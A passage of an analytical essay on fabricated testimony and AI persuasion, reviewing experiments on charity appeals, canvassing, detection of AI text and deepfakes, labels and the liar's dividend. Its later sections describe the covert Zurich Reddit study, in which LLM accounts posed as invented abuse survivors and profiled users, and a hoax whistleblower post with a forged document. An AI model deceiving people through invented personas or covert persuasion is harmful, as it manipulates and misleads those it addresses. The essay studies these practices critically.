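Other studies also found that identifying a victim has little or no effect on helping. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results and found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two. Feldman, one of the three replicators, writes in a signed peer review that the largest studies in that set found almost no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004. When he and his colleagues corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the overall correlation fell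 to 0.002. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 people. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* reports that they too found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

Feldman took part in all of this recent work except Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, so confirmation from other groups would be welcome. But the near-zero result from 12,802 people came from work he wasn't involved in and is hard to explain away. The effect is probably either very small or limited to conditions that nobody has identified yet.

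The charity, not Rokia, tells her story in these experiments, and the groups differ in whether donors read about one girl or many people, so the experiments don't quite test testimony. A first-person account by Rokia's mother might raise more money than a description of Rokia. Still, charities sometimes defend composite or embellished victims by arguing that donors need to read about one identifiable person before they will give. The evidence that this raises more money is now weak, so it can't do much to justify the deception.

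### Stories on the doorstep

Some of the best evidence that personal stories can change attitudes comes from political canvassing. In 2016, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes with Miami voters reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In these conversations, known as deep canvassing, the canvasser listens without judging, asks about the voter's experience of being treated differently, and often tells a story in return.

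Their 2020 study better isolated the effect of the stories from that of the rest of the conversation. It included three field experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters in seven parts of the United States about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, some canvassers only presented arguments, which had no effect on voters' attitudes. Others had the same conversation but also exchanged stories with the voter without passing judgement, which reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months.

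The average change was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to just above the 53rd. That is small, but campaigns rarely change views on such subjects at all, and changes often fade within days. The average also includes everyone who opened the door, even people who cut the conversation short.

The experiment doesn't show that hearing a story would be enough without being listened to, because canvassers in the successful group both told stories and listened. Voters also told stories of their own, which they can't do when reading a paragraph on a website. The canvasser was there in person, able to answer questions and plainly responsible for what she said. On the assurance view, we would expect these features to matter, though the experiment can't separate their effects from those of simple politeness.

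### AI-written stories against AI-written facts

In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, language models persuaded people more with facts than with stories. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK for three studies in which language models tried to change their views on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts, including one to concentrate on facts and evidence, one to share personal experiences and build compelling narratives, and one simply to be as persuasive as possible.

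The information prompt did best, moving opinions by 10.60 points compared with a control group, against 8.34 for the basic instruction to be persuasive. Information beat the basic prompt by 2.29 points and the next-best prompt beat it by 1.37, so storytelling trailed information by at least 0.9 of a point. That difference is modest, and storytelling could still be quite persuasive in absolute terms. The deep canvassing prompt did worse than the basic one, but it told the model to draw out the user's views before arguing, without the exchange of stories that seemed to matter in door-to-door canvassing.

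Hackenburg and colleagues think that models persuade by making many checkable claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than ten under other prompts. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But only 62% of the model's claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78% under the others. A campaign that replaces invented witnesses with many statistics may therefore mislead people just as badly, although anyone who doubts a statistic can look it up.

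Other experiments support this explanation. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that models persuaded voters in three countries mainly with relevant facts and evidence. Scientific American reports that the models were less persuasive when they didn't use evidence, and AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* lists storytelling and testimonials among the less effective strategies. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes earlier work in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories. The effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade without counterevidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models beat skilled human persuaders but lost the advantage when researchers limited how much the models could say.

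Two studies are more favourable to stories. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) asked people who had changed their minds during a discussion with a language model how persuasive its replies had been. They rated 50% of its replies that used a personal story as persuasive, compared with 34% of its logical appeals. But the model was repeating stories that users had told about themselves, which is very different from telling them about a stranger's experience. *ARGUS* (2026) analysed ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. More story-like arguments were more likely to succeed, although stories with more surprise were less likely to. The study was observational, so the people who told stories may have been better at arguing in other ways.

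The chatbot experiments are a weak test of synthetic witnesses, because their participants knew or could guess that they were talking to an AI. The consent form in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies mentioned the possibility, and according to Nature Asia (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. People who know they are talking to a chatbot can tell that a story about its mother's hospital treatment is made up. The results show that people aren't much moved by anecdotes from a machine, but someone fabricating testimony would hide the AI and put a human name on the story.

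*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) comes nearer to that situation. The researchers had Americans read short messages about policies such as a ban on assault weapons, written by GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or ordinary people. In one study, 94% of those who read an AI message thought a human had written it. Readers felt that the human authors told more stories and the AI authors were better informed and more logical. Both kinds of message were about equally persuasive, moving opinions by roughly two to four points out of 100. The models date from 2022, and the researchers didn't tell them to write either stories or facts, so the experiment shows only that a drier style didn't make the AI messages less persuasive.

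Survey experiments can pay people to finish a conversation, but in ordinary life people are free to leave. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups, one of which got a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This had little effect over eight weeks. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, since chatbots can't force anyone into a conversation about politics. Testimonials don't have that limitation, because someone can come across the flood survivor's story on a charity's website or in a friend's feed without choosing to discuss floods.

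### When a personal account outweighs other evidence

Three readers of the flood survivor's paragraph might respond differently. The first lives two streets away and has to decide whether to leave her house tonight. The threat is severe and could affect her personally, so Freling and colleagues' findings suggest that a neighbour's story would move her more than a table of river levels. She may also remember it better. This could save her life if the story is true, but if someone made it up and put the high water at the wrong time or in the wrong street, she has a strong motive to act on it and little time to check.

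The second reader is a councillor who opposes paying for a flood wall. He expects campaigners to quote misleading figures, and would probably respect a woman who lost her kitchen in a flood more than one who had read a report on flood damage. The experiment with the school stories suggests that he might still vote as he had planned. If a long conversation changed his mind, it would more likely be because someone gave him a lot of relevant information, or listened to him and exchanged stories face to face.

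The third reader is a possible donor 200 miles away. A flood there doesn't threaten her, and this is one of the conditions under which Freling and colleagues found statistics more persuasive. The replications also give little reason to think that she will donate more because the appeal names one victim. She may well admire the survivor, but respect, belief and donations are separate outcomes. The charity invented the survivor to increase donations, the outcome for which the evidence is weakest.

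## Experiments on detection, labels and suspicion of true accounts

Readers of the flood survivor's paragraph could protect themselves if they could tell that nobody had lived through the events it describes, or if it were labeled as machine-written. Experiments suggest that people are bad at detecting such fakes, and that labels affect responses to pictures and stories more than responses to arguments. Researchers know less about whether fakes make people doubt real survivors, because they have mostly studied suspicion of news reports and videos.

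### Telling lies from truth

Psychologists were testing whether people can spot liars long before language models existed. In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

An impression that someone is honest is therefore weak evidence that they are. Listeners judge about 61% of truths and 53% of lies to be honest, a likelihood ratio of about 1.15. A listener who initially thought a speaker equally likely to be lying or telling the truth should, after forming this impression, be only 54% sure that the speaker was telling the truth.

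The four meta-analyses in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) suggest that people detect lies poorly because liars and truth-tellers behave so similarly. People mostly rely on signs that do go with lying, but those signs are too faint to help much. This counts against the popular explanation that people look for the wrong signs, such as shifty eyes, and it supports Michaelian's objection to Elizabeth Fricker.

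The communication researcher Timothy Levine thinks people seldom monitor speakers closely. According to his 2014 truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. Levine considers this presumption highly adaptive because most communication is honest. Reid said much the same about credulity in 1764.

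Bond and DePaulo's figures show why the default is sensible. Suppose 90% of speakers are honest. A hearer who believes everybody is right 90% of the time, while one who relies on her own impressions, at the average rates, is right only 60% of the time:

0.9 × 0.61 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.596

Believing everybody is the better policy as long as more than about 55% of speakers are honest. It is a bad policy on a website where most accounts are fake, but a reader may be unable to tell that she is on one. Nothing in the survivor's paragraph would make her suspicious, because the story is coherent, contradicts no known fact, and seems to come from a woman with no obvious reason to lie.

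### Recognising machine-written accounts

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed about 4,600 people short self-descriptions of the kind people post when looking for work, a date or somewhere to stay. Participants tried to identify the ones written by a language model and did little better than guessing. They were 5% more likely to attribute a description to AI if it contained grammatical problems, although such descriptions were 15% less likely to come from AI. They also took first-person wording and talk of family as signs of a human author, but neither was a useful guide.

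The researchers then trained software to predict these judgements and used it to produce AI-written descriptions that people would think were human-written. Participants rated these descriptions as more human than the ones people had written. "I carried my son upstairs and went back for my mother" uses the first person and mentions family, so participants would probably have thought a person wrote it too.

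Those models are now long out of date, but readers don't seem to have learned to detect text from newer ones. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies published in 2025 and early 2026, which gave 34 estimates of how accurately people identify AI content. Of the 24 estimates for text, only two were clearly above chance. Twelve of the studies had fewer than 25 raters, so some may have missed a modest ability, but the results of the larger studies aren't encouraging either.

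Some of the studies used texts that resemble testimony. In one, 151 consumers judged whether restaurant reviews were genuine or AI-generated, and were right 53.2% of the time. In another, 80 people made 800 such judgements and got about half of them right. Hungarian readers did better, correctly identifying the author of 66% of narratives in their own language. Seventeen people who read medical school applications judged 56% of personal statements correctly, but two raters for a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99%. Two raters are a small sample, but their results may show that someone who knows one kind of document very well can notice what others miss.

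People also detect machines better when they are looking for them. In a small study of 21 women, included in Ramos's review, those who knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't know. Most detection experiments ask participants whether AI produced something, which alerts them to the possibility. Visitors to a charity's website get no such warning, so they probably do worse.

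Questioning the supposed witness may not help much either. In the Turing test study that gave GPT-4.5 a young, slangy persona, interrogators had five minutes to question both the model and a person, and they judged the model to be the human 73% of the time.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would flag the draft that a real survivor adopted and pass a story that the volunteer made up and typed himself.

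### Photographs, voices and video

Someone who invents a survivor's testimony can also generate photographs to support it. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, including damaged cars, receipts and weather damage. They had GPT-4o describe each photograph and used six image generators to make fakes from the descriptions. They told the generators to include the poor lighting and clutter of real snapshots.

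The 136 people who judged the pictures were right 64.8% of the time overall. On pictures from the two best generators, they scored 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than chance. An average across old and new generators can be misleading because a fabricator can choose the best generator.

Tan and colleagues also gave the task to four AI models. The models never mistook a genuine photograph for a fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the pictures from the hardest generator. If a model calls a photograph fake, that is very strong evidence that it is. If the model calls it genuine, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, so a newspaper would have learned almost nothing from a model calling the survivor's picture genuine.

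Synthetic voices seem somewhat easier to detect. Ramos found only three estimates for voices, but all were above chance, and 36 Korean listeners identified the type of voice correctly in 75.4% of trials. In the largest of the three studies, with 294 listeners, the researchers nevertheless concluded that people are poorly equipped to identify voice clones.

For video, *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded viewers' answers, brain activity and eye movements. Neither the brain activity nor the eye movements distinguished real videos from fakes, so viewers who said they couldn't tell were not detecting the fakes unconsciously. On one set of deepfakes of familiar people, accuracy was only about 23%. This may be because those people were heavily filmed public figures, which gave generators more footage to learn from, rather than because viewers knew them. Generators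 would have less footage of a flood survivor, but viewers wouldn't know how she normally looks or sounds either.

### What labels change

*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which people saw social media posts with AI-generated images, and some of the posts carried a label. The label somewhat reduced belief in a post's main claims, by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. It also made people slightly less likely to say they would share the post.

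Labeling policy arguments as AI-written made no clear difference to how persuasive they were. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read an argument by GPT-4o for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. The arguments moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label reduced this by about one point compared with the human label, which could easily be due to chance, even though 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Older readers did seem to be less persuaded when they saw the AI label.

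The two findings are compatible. A picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody photographed the flood, so learning that a machine made the picture removes the reason to believe it. The quality of an argument for paying athletes doesn't depend on who wrote it. The survivor's paragraph is more like the picture. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce persuasion more when a model writes personal, human-sounding appeals, unlike the messages they tested.

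Experiments with stories support that expectation. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes how Haoran Chu and Sixiao Liu gave people stories by human authors and ChatGPT's versions of the same stories. Chu and Liu write in Down To Earth that more than 2,000 people took part and that half the stories were labeled as written by AI. According to the abstract, reprinted by Neuroscience News, the label made readers less absorbed, more inclined to argue back and less likely to adopt the beliefs a story supported. Readers reacted to the label whether a person or ChatGPT had written the story.

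Readers also think less of the author when they learn that AI was involved. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 participants generally found such writing less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable after disclosure, especially when it was social or emotional. The effect was smaller when they could see that a person had put in effort.

For *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, Shen, DiPaola and colleagues (2024) asked 985 people to write a personal story and then read two others, one by a person and one by a language model. They generally felt more empathy for the human's story whether or not they knew which was which, but the gap was wider when they knew. The model's stories may have been less moving, and current models may write better ones. *AI art fails to trigger the same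 empathy as human works* (Petrova, 2026) describes a different kind of experiment, in which people who believed that AI had made a work of art felt less empathy for its subjects.

There are exceptions. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* reports fundraising experiments in which AI narrators did better in the first person and human narrators in the third, the opposite of what one of the researchers had predicted. The experiments measured people's intention to donate, which may not match what they would give. A meta-analysis of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, cited in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, found that AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, though AI was worse at changing intentions. That average covers everything from newsreaders to live chat, so it is weak evidence about stories of personal suffering.

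A label may also fail to undo an account's effect on someone who has already taken it in. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Deepfakes in Court*, a legal article, explains that a correction leaves the original information in memory, where the two compete. It also cites a 2020 study in which corrections were less effective when the misinformation seemed to come from a credible source. Red Sky Alliance's *Exposed Deepfakes Can Still Cloud Judgement* describes research in which people kept relying on a video they knew was fake. If accounts of suffering work the same way, a note at the bottom of the charity's page would be less useful than one above the woman's name.

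Much of the harm from labels will fall on honest people. A survivor who says that a model helped her write may seem less trustworthy and less caring, while a volunteer who invents a survivor can leave the label off. The survivor might do better to explain what she did herself, for example that she told the story by phone and corrected the times, since the penalty for using a model was smaller when human effort was visible.

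### Suspicion of genuine accounts

Readers may suspect that a truthful witness used AI even if she says nothing about it. In the school district experiment in *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, the researchers asked parents whether they thought AI had generated the stories they had read. Among parents who had read AI-written stories about experiences, 38.8% said yes, as did 28.0% of the control group, whose stories weren't AI-generated. The question itself may have suggested the idea to them. When the researchers told the control group that AI hadn't generated their stories, some said that this made the stories more trustworthy.

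Merely suspecting that AI helped write a message can make people respond to it less warmly. In the experiments behind Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, people received sympathetic replies that they believed came from a human or an AI. The more they suspected, without being prompted, that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply, the less empathic and supportive they found it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* explains that AI had generated all the replies, so these participants were partly right. A person who wrote every word herself could face the same suspicion.

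The best-known evidence that warnings can reduce belief in true information comes from *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024). Its three online experiments, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips, news coverage of misinformation and some redesigned alternatives. All of them reduced belief in false information, but they also made true information less credible.

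That could happen even if the warnings didn't teach people to tell true from false. A reader who becomes more doubtful of everything will reject more falsehoods and more truths. Her judgments could still improve overall if falsehoods were common in what she reads, but they could get worse if falsehoods were rare. Hoes and colleagues measured belief in factual claims, though, and people might be more or less reluctant to doubt a victim.

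Researchers at Swansea University found something similar with videos. Their project, Trust in User-Generated Evidence (TRUE), concerns recordings that ordinary people make on their own devices and that are later used as legal evidence. *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence*, by Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht, describes an experiment in which participants learned how well they had spotted deepfakes. The feedback didn't make them more accurate, but it made them more suspicious of later videos. A reader who discovers that a charity has fooled her might respond similarly, although the participants were judging videos and knew they were being tested.

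McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen (2026) interviewed 12 judges of the International Criminal Court for *New evidence, new challenges*. Two of the judges first learned about deepfakes from the consent form for the interview. One of them had then spent a weekend reading about the dangers, and the interviewers tried to reassure the judge that a convincing fake of the relevant kind would be hard to make.

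But awareness of deepfakes doesn't always make people doubt everything they see. In an earlier TRUE study, described in *Trust in Evidence in an Era of Deepfakes*, people who judged a genuine video from the war in Syria did not tend to disbelieve it by default. They considered the background voices, whether a bystander was present and the technical quality of the recording. A written account gives readers much less to examine.

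Outside the laboratory, people sometimes dismiss real footage. The Independent's *Study finds 'deepfakes' from Ukraine war undermining trust in conflict footage* reports that researchers who analysed online discussion of the war were surprised by how much of the misinformation consisted of claims that real media were deepfakes. They warned that efforts to raise awareness of deepfakes might weaken trust in legitimate videos. It is hard to know how many of these commenters would have believed the footage if they had never heard of deepfakes, since people found reasons to reject the other side's evidence long before deepfakes existed.

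Comments can also be ambiguous. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of reactions to footage from Sudan, used a single "distrusting" label both for comments that doubted the footage and for comments that doubted the story told about it. The single label fits how people write online, but a count of such comments can't show how much of the distrust comes from fear of fakes.

### Measuring the liar's dividend

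Chesney and Citron's liar's dividend is easier to test, because researchers can give people a true report and vary what the accused person says about it. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) did this in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned about a real politician's scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. The statement either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents to rally the politician's supporters.

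Both versions increased support for the politician across parties when participants had read about the scandal. Williamson points out in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* that the false denial also worked better than apologising or staying silent. The denials had little or no effect when participants had watched a video of the scandal. The denials also didn't reduce general trust in the media, and Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

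The lack of an effect for video suggests that recordings still served as Rini's backstop at the time. The researchers ran these experiments before tools that generate realistic video from a written description were widely used, so the result could well differ now. Written reports, where the dividend did appear, are how most victims' accounts reach the public. But support for a politician doesn't necessarily show belief in his innocence, since some voters may have thought him guilty and liked his defiance.

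The tactic still seems to be rare in court. In a survey reported by Starling Lab (2026), 98% of the more than 900 US federal judges who responded had never encountered a deepfake challenge. A Just Security article by researchers from the TRUE project and the human rights organisation WITNESS likewise reports that lawyers often challenge recordings by ordinary people but seldom suggest that AI made them. A judge can ask lawyers for evidence, which gives them a reason for restraint that online commenters don't have. The same article describes a burden that court records don't show, which is that groups that document abuses may have to prove that every clip is genuine, while the people they accuse can call clips fake without penalty.

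### A mock jury and an unknown witness

In September 2023, the TRUE project staged and filmed a mock trial with a former judge of the International Criminal Court and experienced barristers. The fictional defendant was a Saudi air force pilot charged with a war crime. According to Swansea University, the prosecution argued that he had bombed a street in the Yemeni capital, Sana'a, and then attacked it again while rescuers were working. His lawyers replied that he had carried out only one strike, somewhere else, early in the morning, and that no civilians were harmed.

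The main evidence was a real video from Twitter that seemed to show the second strike. Nobody knew who had filmed it. Bellingcat, which specialises in online investigations, had verified it, and one of its analysts testified and faced cross-examination. The defence argued that jurors shouldn't rely too heavily on a video when they couldn't hear from the person who filmed it.

Jenkins and colleagues showed the film to mock jurors and analysed the language of their deliberations. They report that the juries generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert. The jurors mostly discussed whether the evidence was strong enough to convict, and deepfakes were not a central topic. However, the jurors were uneasy about relying on the video because the person who made it couldn't testify.

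That reaction is reassuring for anyone who fears that juries will reject real footage, though it comes from a single case with a respected expert, and the defence gave jurors little reason to think about AI. The jurors' unease also fits the assurance view fairly well, because even after expert analysis had persuaded them that the video was real, they wanted to hear from someone who had been there and could answer for it. A reductionist would instead say that the absent filmer could have told them what happened before and after the recording.

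### The missing experiment

The claim that synthetic testimony harms real victims depends on what people do after they encounter a fake. No experiment has turned up that showed people a fabricated victim account, revealed that it was fake and then measured their belief in a real one. The studies of warnings, feedback and political denials each resemble part of that sequence, but they measure belief in factual claims, suspicion of videos or support for politicians.

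A direct test would be fairly simple. One group could read the invented survivor's story and then learn that a charity volunteer had made it up with AI. A second group could read an equally convincing but false river level and then learn that it was false, while a third read something unrelated. Everyone would then judge several new accounts from other floods, some genuine and some invented. If the first group doubted genuine survivors more than the second did, made-up testimony would be doing a kind of damage that ordinary falsehoods don't. Including invented accounts would show whether people had become better judges or merely more suspicious.

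The researchers would also need to repeat the questions weeks later to see whether any general suspicion lasts, because people may quickly go back to presuming honesty. They could vary who the genuine survivor is to test whether a fake account makes readers doubt a refugee more than a homeowner with the same story.

It is also unclear whether fakes can alter what genuine witnesses remember. In older studies, suggestion and simple altered media gave people false memories. *AI-generated media and the erosion of trust in legal settings* (2025), a review of work on evidence and memory, found no research that directly tested whether generative AI can do the same. A woman who has read vivid invented accounts of the flood could sincerely report a detail from one of them as her own memory.

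Until someone runs the main experiment, we can only guess how much fakes harm genuine victims. The shelter calculation assumed a reader who adjusts perfectly for fakes. If Levine is right, many real readers will adjust too little or not at all until something makes them suspicious. The mother would then lose less credibility than calculated, and the fabricator would fool more people.

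## Made-up witnesses in the field

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were being studied. The researchers ran 34 accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Language models wrote all of the comments, often in the voice of an invented person.

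### The Zurich study

One account wrote, "I'm a male survivor of (willing to call it) statutory rape", and described being targeted at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. Others claimed to be a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) also list a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

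The invented survivor said he wasn't especially traumatised and that women have it worse. The invented Black man wrote that being Black lends itself to a "victim game". People who seem to speak against their own group are unusually easy to believe, because Hume's warning about interested witnesses doesn't apply to them. A real male survivor who read the thread would have found someone apparently like him playing down the effects of such abuse.

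The researchers' extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how they produced the comments. A model first filtered out posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three treatments. For each post, models drafted 16 replies, another model ranked the drafts in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content.

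They measured success by counting "deltas". On r/changemyview, the person who posted an opinion awards a delta to a commenter who makes them reconsider or modify it.

| Treatment | What the AI had to work with | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post, plus guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% |
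| Community-aligned | The post, and further training on comments that had earned deltas before | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI comments therefore did three to six times as well as human ones. The personalised treatment outperformed about 98% of the forum's "experts", people who had already earned at least 30 deltas. To personalise a comment, a model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. This was the most intrusive part of the study, and it may not have helped. Each treatment had roughly 160 posts, so the gap between 17% and 18% amounts to about two deltas.

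The AI's advantage over humans is probably real, but it could be a good deal smaller than the headline figures. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but discarded those that the posters later deleted, which left 478. If none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the overall success rate would fall from about 15% to about 7%. The Decoder reported 137 deltas from 1,783 comments for the whole study, a rate of nearly 8%. That is still more than twice the human rate, which might also fall if someone counted it the same way.

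Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, suggest that some of the posters may also have been bots, in which case language models were persuading other language models. But these bots would have read the human comments too, so they could explain the gap only if they preferred machine-written arguments.

A delta also tends to overstate persuasion, because it records what someone said on the day and because people come to r/changemyview asking for counterarguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a covert chatbot whose users hadn't asked for counterarguments moved opinion by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

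### Whether the invented identities persuaded anyone

The design can't show that the made-up survivor or the made-up Black man changed any minds, because it didn't compare comments with invented identities to comments without them. In his blog post *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison quotes a planned prompt in which the researchers told the model not to lie about facts and real events, but allowed it to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". The researchers apparently didn't count inventing a persona's past as lying about facts.

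Willison points out that the study may have compared debaters who could invent experiences with debaters who mostly stuck to the truth. An honest commenter who has never been abused can't claim to be a survivor when replying to a post about abuse. A human who was willing to lie might have done as well as the AI.

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of 1,532 of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to code each one. In this coding, 43% of the comments claimed an identity, such as immigrant, lawyer or survivor, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which a commenter can do without claiming an identity, for example by mentioning builders he has met. Only 4% cited formal credentials. The most common kind of authority, in 75% of comments, was an outside source such as a law or a research report.

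In earlier studies of the same forum, most human counterarguments made no appeal to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. By this rough comparison, the AI accounts used both more personal experience and more citations than people do, and either could explain their success. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to favour citations as the explanation, since models in those experiments persuaded people more with facts than with stories.

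Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the deltas of comments that claimed an identity with those of comments that didn't, though someone still could. With 657 comments that claimed an identity, 875 that didn't, and a success rate of about 8%, a true difference of four percentage points would probably be detectable. The difference would be hard to interpret because the planned prompt told the model to suit its strategy to the tone of the post, so it could come from the posts themselves. People who write about sexual violence may award deltas more or less readily than people who write about public transport, whoever replies to them. A proper test would give one model the same posts and forbid it to invent experiences in a random half of cases.

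### How the forum and the university responded

On 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the moderators what they had done. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed an ethics complaint and asked the university to discourage publication. They also objected that the researchers had switched from "values based arguments", which the university's ethics committee had approved, to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

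The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It said it couldn't stop publication, and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate because they were important and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The moderators told the forum's members about the study on 26 April.

Two days later, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make formal legal demands. Reddit banned all the accounts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university then said the researchers had decided not to publish. The university also said its ethics committee had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the forum's rules, but that this advice wasn't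 binding. The article also quotes a prompt for profiling the forum's members, in which the researchers falsely told the model that the members had given informed consent.

It is unclear who was responsible. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says the lead researcher left in September 2024, before starting the study. The researchers, who remain anonymous, eventually issued a "full and deeply felt apology". Their abstract still circulates because the news site Retraction Watch had downloaded a copy.

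In its first defence, the university considered only harm to the people the accounts had replied to. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, worried about everyone else on the forum and asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. One commenter on the article wrote that if such accounts became common, they would stop letting anything online change their mind. That is one person's prediction about themselves, and nobody seems to have measured whether the forum's members now believe real survivors less. But the shelter calculation predicts this loss of trust, and a committee that looks only for trauma will miss it.

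Researchers had other ways to study the question. OpenAI had tested its models with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. The moderators say they have often helped researchers who asked first.

### The food-delivery whistleblower

On 2 January 2026, an account called Trowaway_whistleblow posted a confession on Reddit. The writer claimed to be a drunk, angry developer at a large food-delivery company, using a library's internet connection. He said the company slowed down ordinary orders to make paid "priority" ones look fast, and gave each driver a "desperation score". By his account, drivers who accepted badly paid jobs without hesitating got a high score, and the system then stopped showing them better ones.

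The post collected over 87,000 upvotes, according to PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral. Then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back*, and a screenshot of it on X had more than 36 million views. Pringle (2026) reports in *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim* that DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, replied that his company did nothing of the kind and that he would fire anyone who tolerated it.

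In *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, explains how he found out that a Reddit post about food delivery was false. He had wanted the story to be true. Newton messaged the post's author, who replied within nine minutes and made frequent spelling mistakes that hadn't appeared in the post. When Newton asked for proof of identity, the author sent a photograph of what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge, with the name hidden.

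The next morning he sent an 18-page document, marked "Confidential", that appeared to come from a behavioural economics division at Uber. It was full of charts and formulas, and Newton admits that it fooled him at first. It described the desperation score in detail and proposed listening through drivers' phones for crying. It also supported every other claim in the post, including ones about dealing with regulators that didn't belong in a technical paper.

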